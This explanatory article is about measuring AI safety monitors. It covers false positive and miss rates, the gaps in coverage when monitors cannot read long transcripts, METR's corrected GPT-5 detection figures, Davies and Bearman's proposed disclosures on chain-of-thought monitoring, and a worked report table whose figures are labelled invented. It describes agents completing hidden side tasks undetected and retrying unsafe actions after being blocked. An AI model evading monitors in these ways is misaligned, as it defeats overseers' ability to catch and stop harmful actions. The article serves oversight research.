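METR fixes the false positive rate at 5% so that readers can compare monitors that use their scores differently, since each monitor is allowed to flag the same share of innocent runs. METR chose 5% because it is fairly low but doesn't require a huge number of innocent runs to set the threshold, whereas a rate of 0.1% would require thousands.

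A gate may need a much stricter threshold, because a 5% false positive rate per action would interrupt almost every long safe episode. METR's 5% is per run, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Reporting the miss rate at several false positive rates would serve both purposes.

METR's main measure also depends on the agent's skill. It is the share of all runs in which the agent completes the second task and the monitor doesn't detect it, so a less skilled agent makes the monitor look better. METR therefore also gives results for only the runs in which the agent succeeded, which is closer to a miss rate.

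The results also depended on how many transcripts each monitor could read. METR gave transcripts that were too long for a monitor a suspicion score of 0, as a fail-open gate would. This happened in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek R1. If a monitor couldn't read 23% of the runs it should have caught, and caught 60% of the rest, its measured recall would be about 46%. Reporting the share of unread runs separately from recall on the readable ones shows whether the developer needs a better monitor or just a way to split long transcripts.

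Publishing the number of caught and missed runs for each monitor would make errors in reported detection rates easier for others to find. METR originally reported that monitors caught GPT-5 in 39% of runs when they couldn't see its reasoning and 92% when they could. It corrected these figures to 30% and 88% in January 2026, and to 52% and 80% in July. The apparent benefit of reading the reasoning went from 53 percentage points to 58 and then to 28.

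Developers' own disclosures are the subject of Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which concerns monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They propose that developers report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design;
- how easily people can read the reasoning;
- whether it reflects how the model actually reached its answer;
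- what share of harmful behavior gets past the monitor;
- how much the reasoning improves detection compared with seeing only the model's actions.

The fourth item is a miss rate, and Davies and Bearman also want developers to explain any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use. This is valuable because a good result for a test version may not apply to the deployed one. But the item doesn't include a false positive rate, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Davies and Bearman also leave coverage out of scope, although they note that testers have found weaknesses in it.

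Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report some of the five items, but no company reports all of them. Each item has appeared in at least one company's disclosures, so reporting them is feasible. The companies use different tests and measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

A miss rate is also specific to the agent being monitored. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. A miss rate measured on an earlier model could therefore understate Astra's, even with the same monitor. A report should name the versions of both the agent and the monitor, and the developer should repeat the test when either changes.

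### A model report for the worked example

The report below covers the 100,000 actions in the worked example. The original counts are unchanged, and the results of the class tests, label checks and live reruns are invented. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Versions | Agent 2.1, monitor 1.4, monitor rules dated May 1 |
| Operating point | Threshold 0.6, chosen on separate data for a false positive rate of 1% per action |
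| Coverage | All 100,000 proposed actions reached the monitor, and it gave a verdict on each |
| False positive rate | 990 of about 99,000 safe actions, or 1.0% (0.9% to 1.1%) |
| False negative rate | About 98 of 998 unsafe actions, or 9.8% (5% to 17%). Reviewers found 900 unsafe actions among all 1,890 flagged, and 10 in a random sample of 10,000 from the 98,110 unflagged |
| Miss rate by class, 50 planted cases each | Database deletions: 5 missed, 10% (4% to 21%). Emails that leak personal data: 12 missed, 24% (14% to 37%). Unauthorized payments: 1 missed, 2% (0.4% to 10%) |
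| Label quality | Two people labeled every flagged action, and a third settled disagreements. Audit reviewers recognized 95 of 100 known unsafe actions mixed into the unflagged sample, so the true number of misses may be about 5% higher |
| Base rate and precision | About 1.0% of proposed actions were unsafe, and 48% of flagged actions were unsafe. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 8% |
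| Executed unsafe-action rate | 0.1% of proposed actions (0.05% to 0.18%), assuming that the gate blocks every flagged action and the agent doesn't react |
| Live reruns | 200 tasks of about 100 actions each. The agent carried out at least one unsafe action in 127 and 125 tasks in two sets of runs without the gate, and in 34 tasks with it, or 17% (12% to 23%). The per-action rates predicted 9.5%. Most of the difference came from retries after a block |
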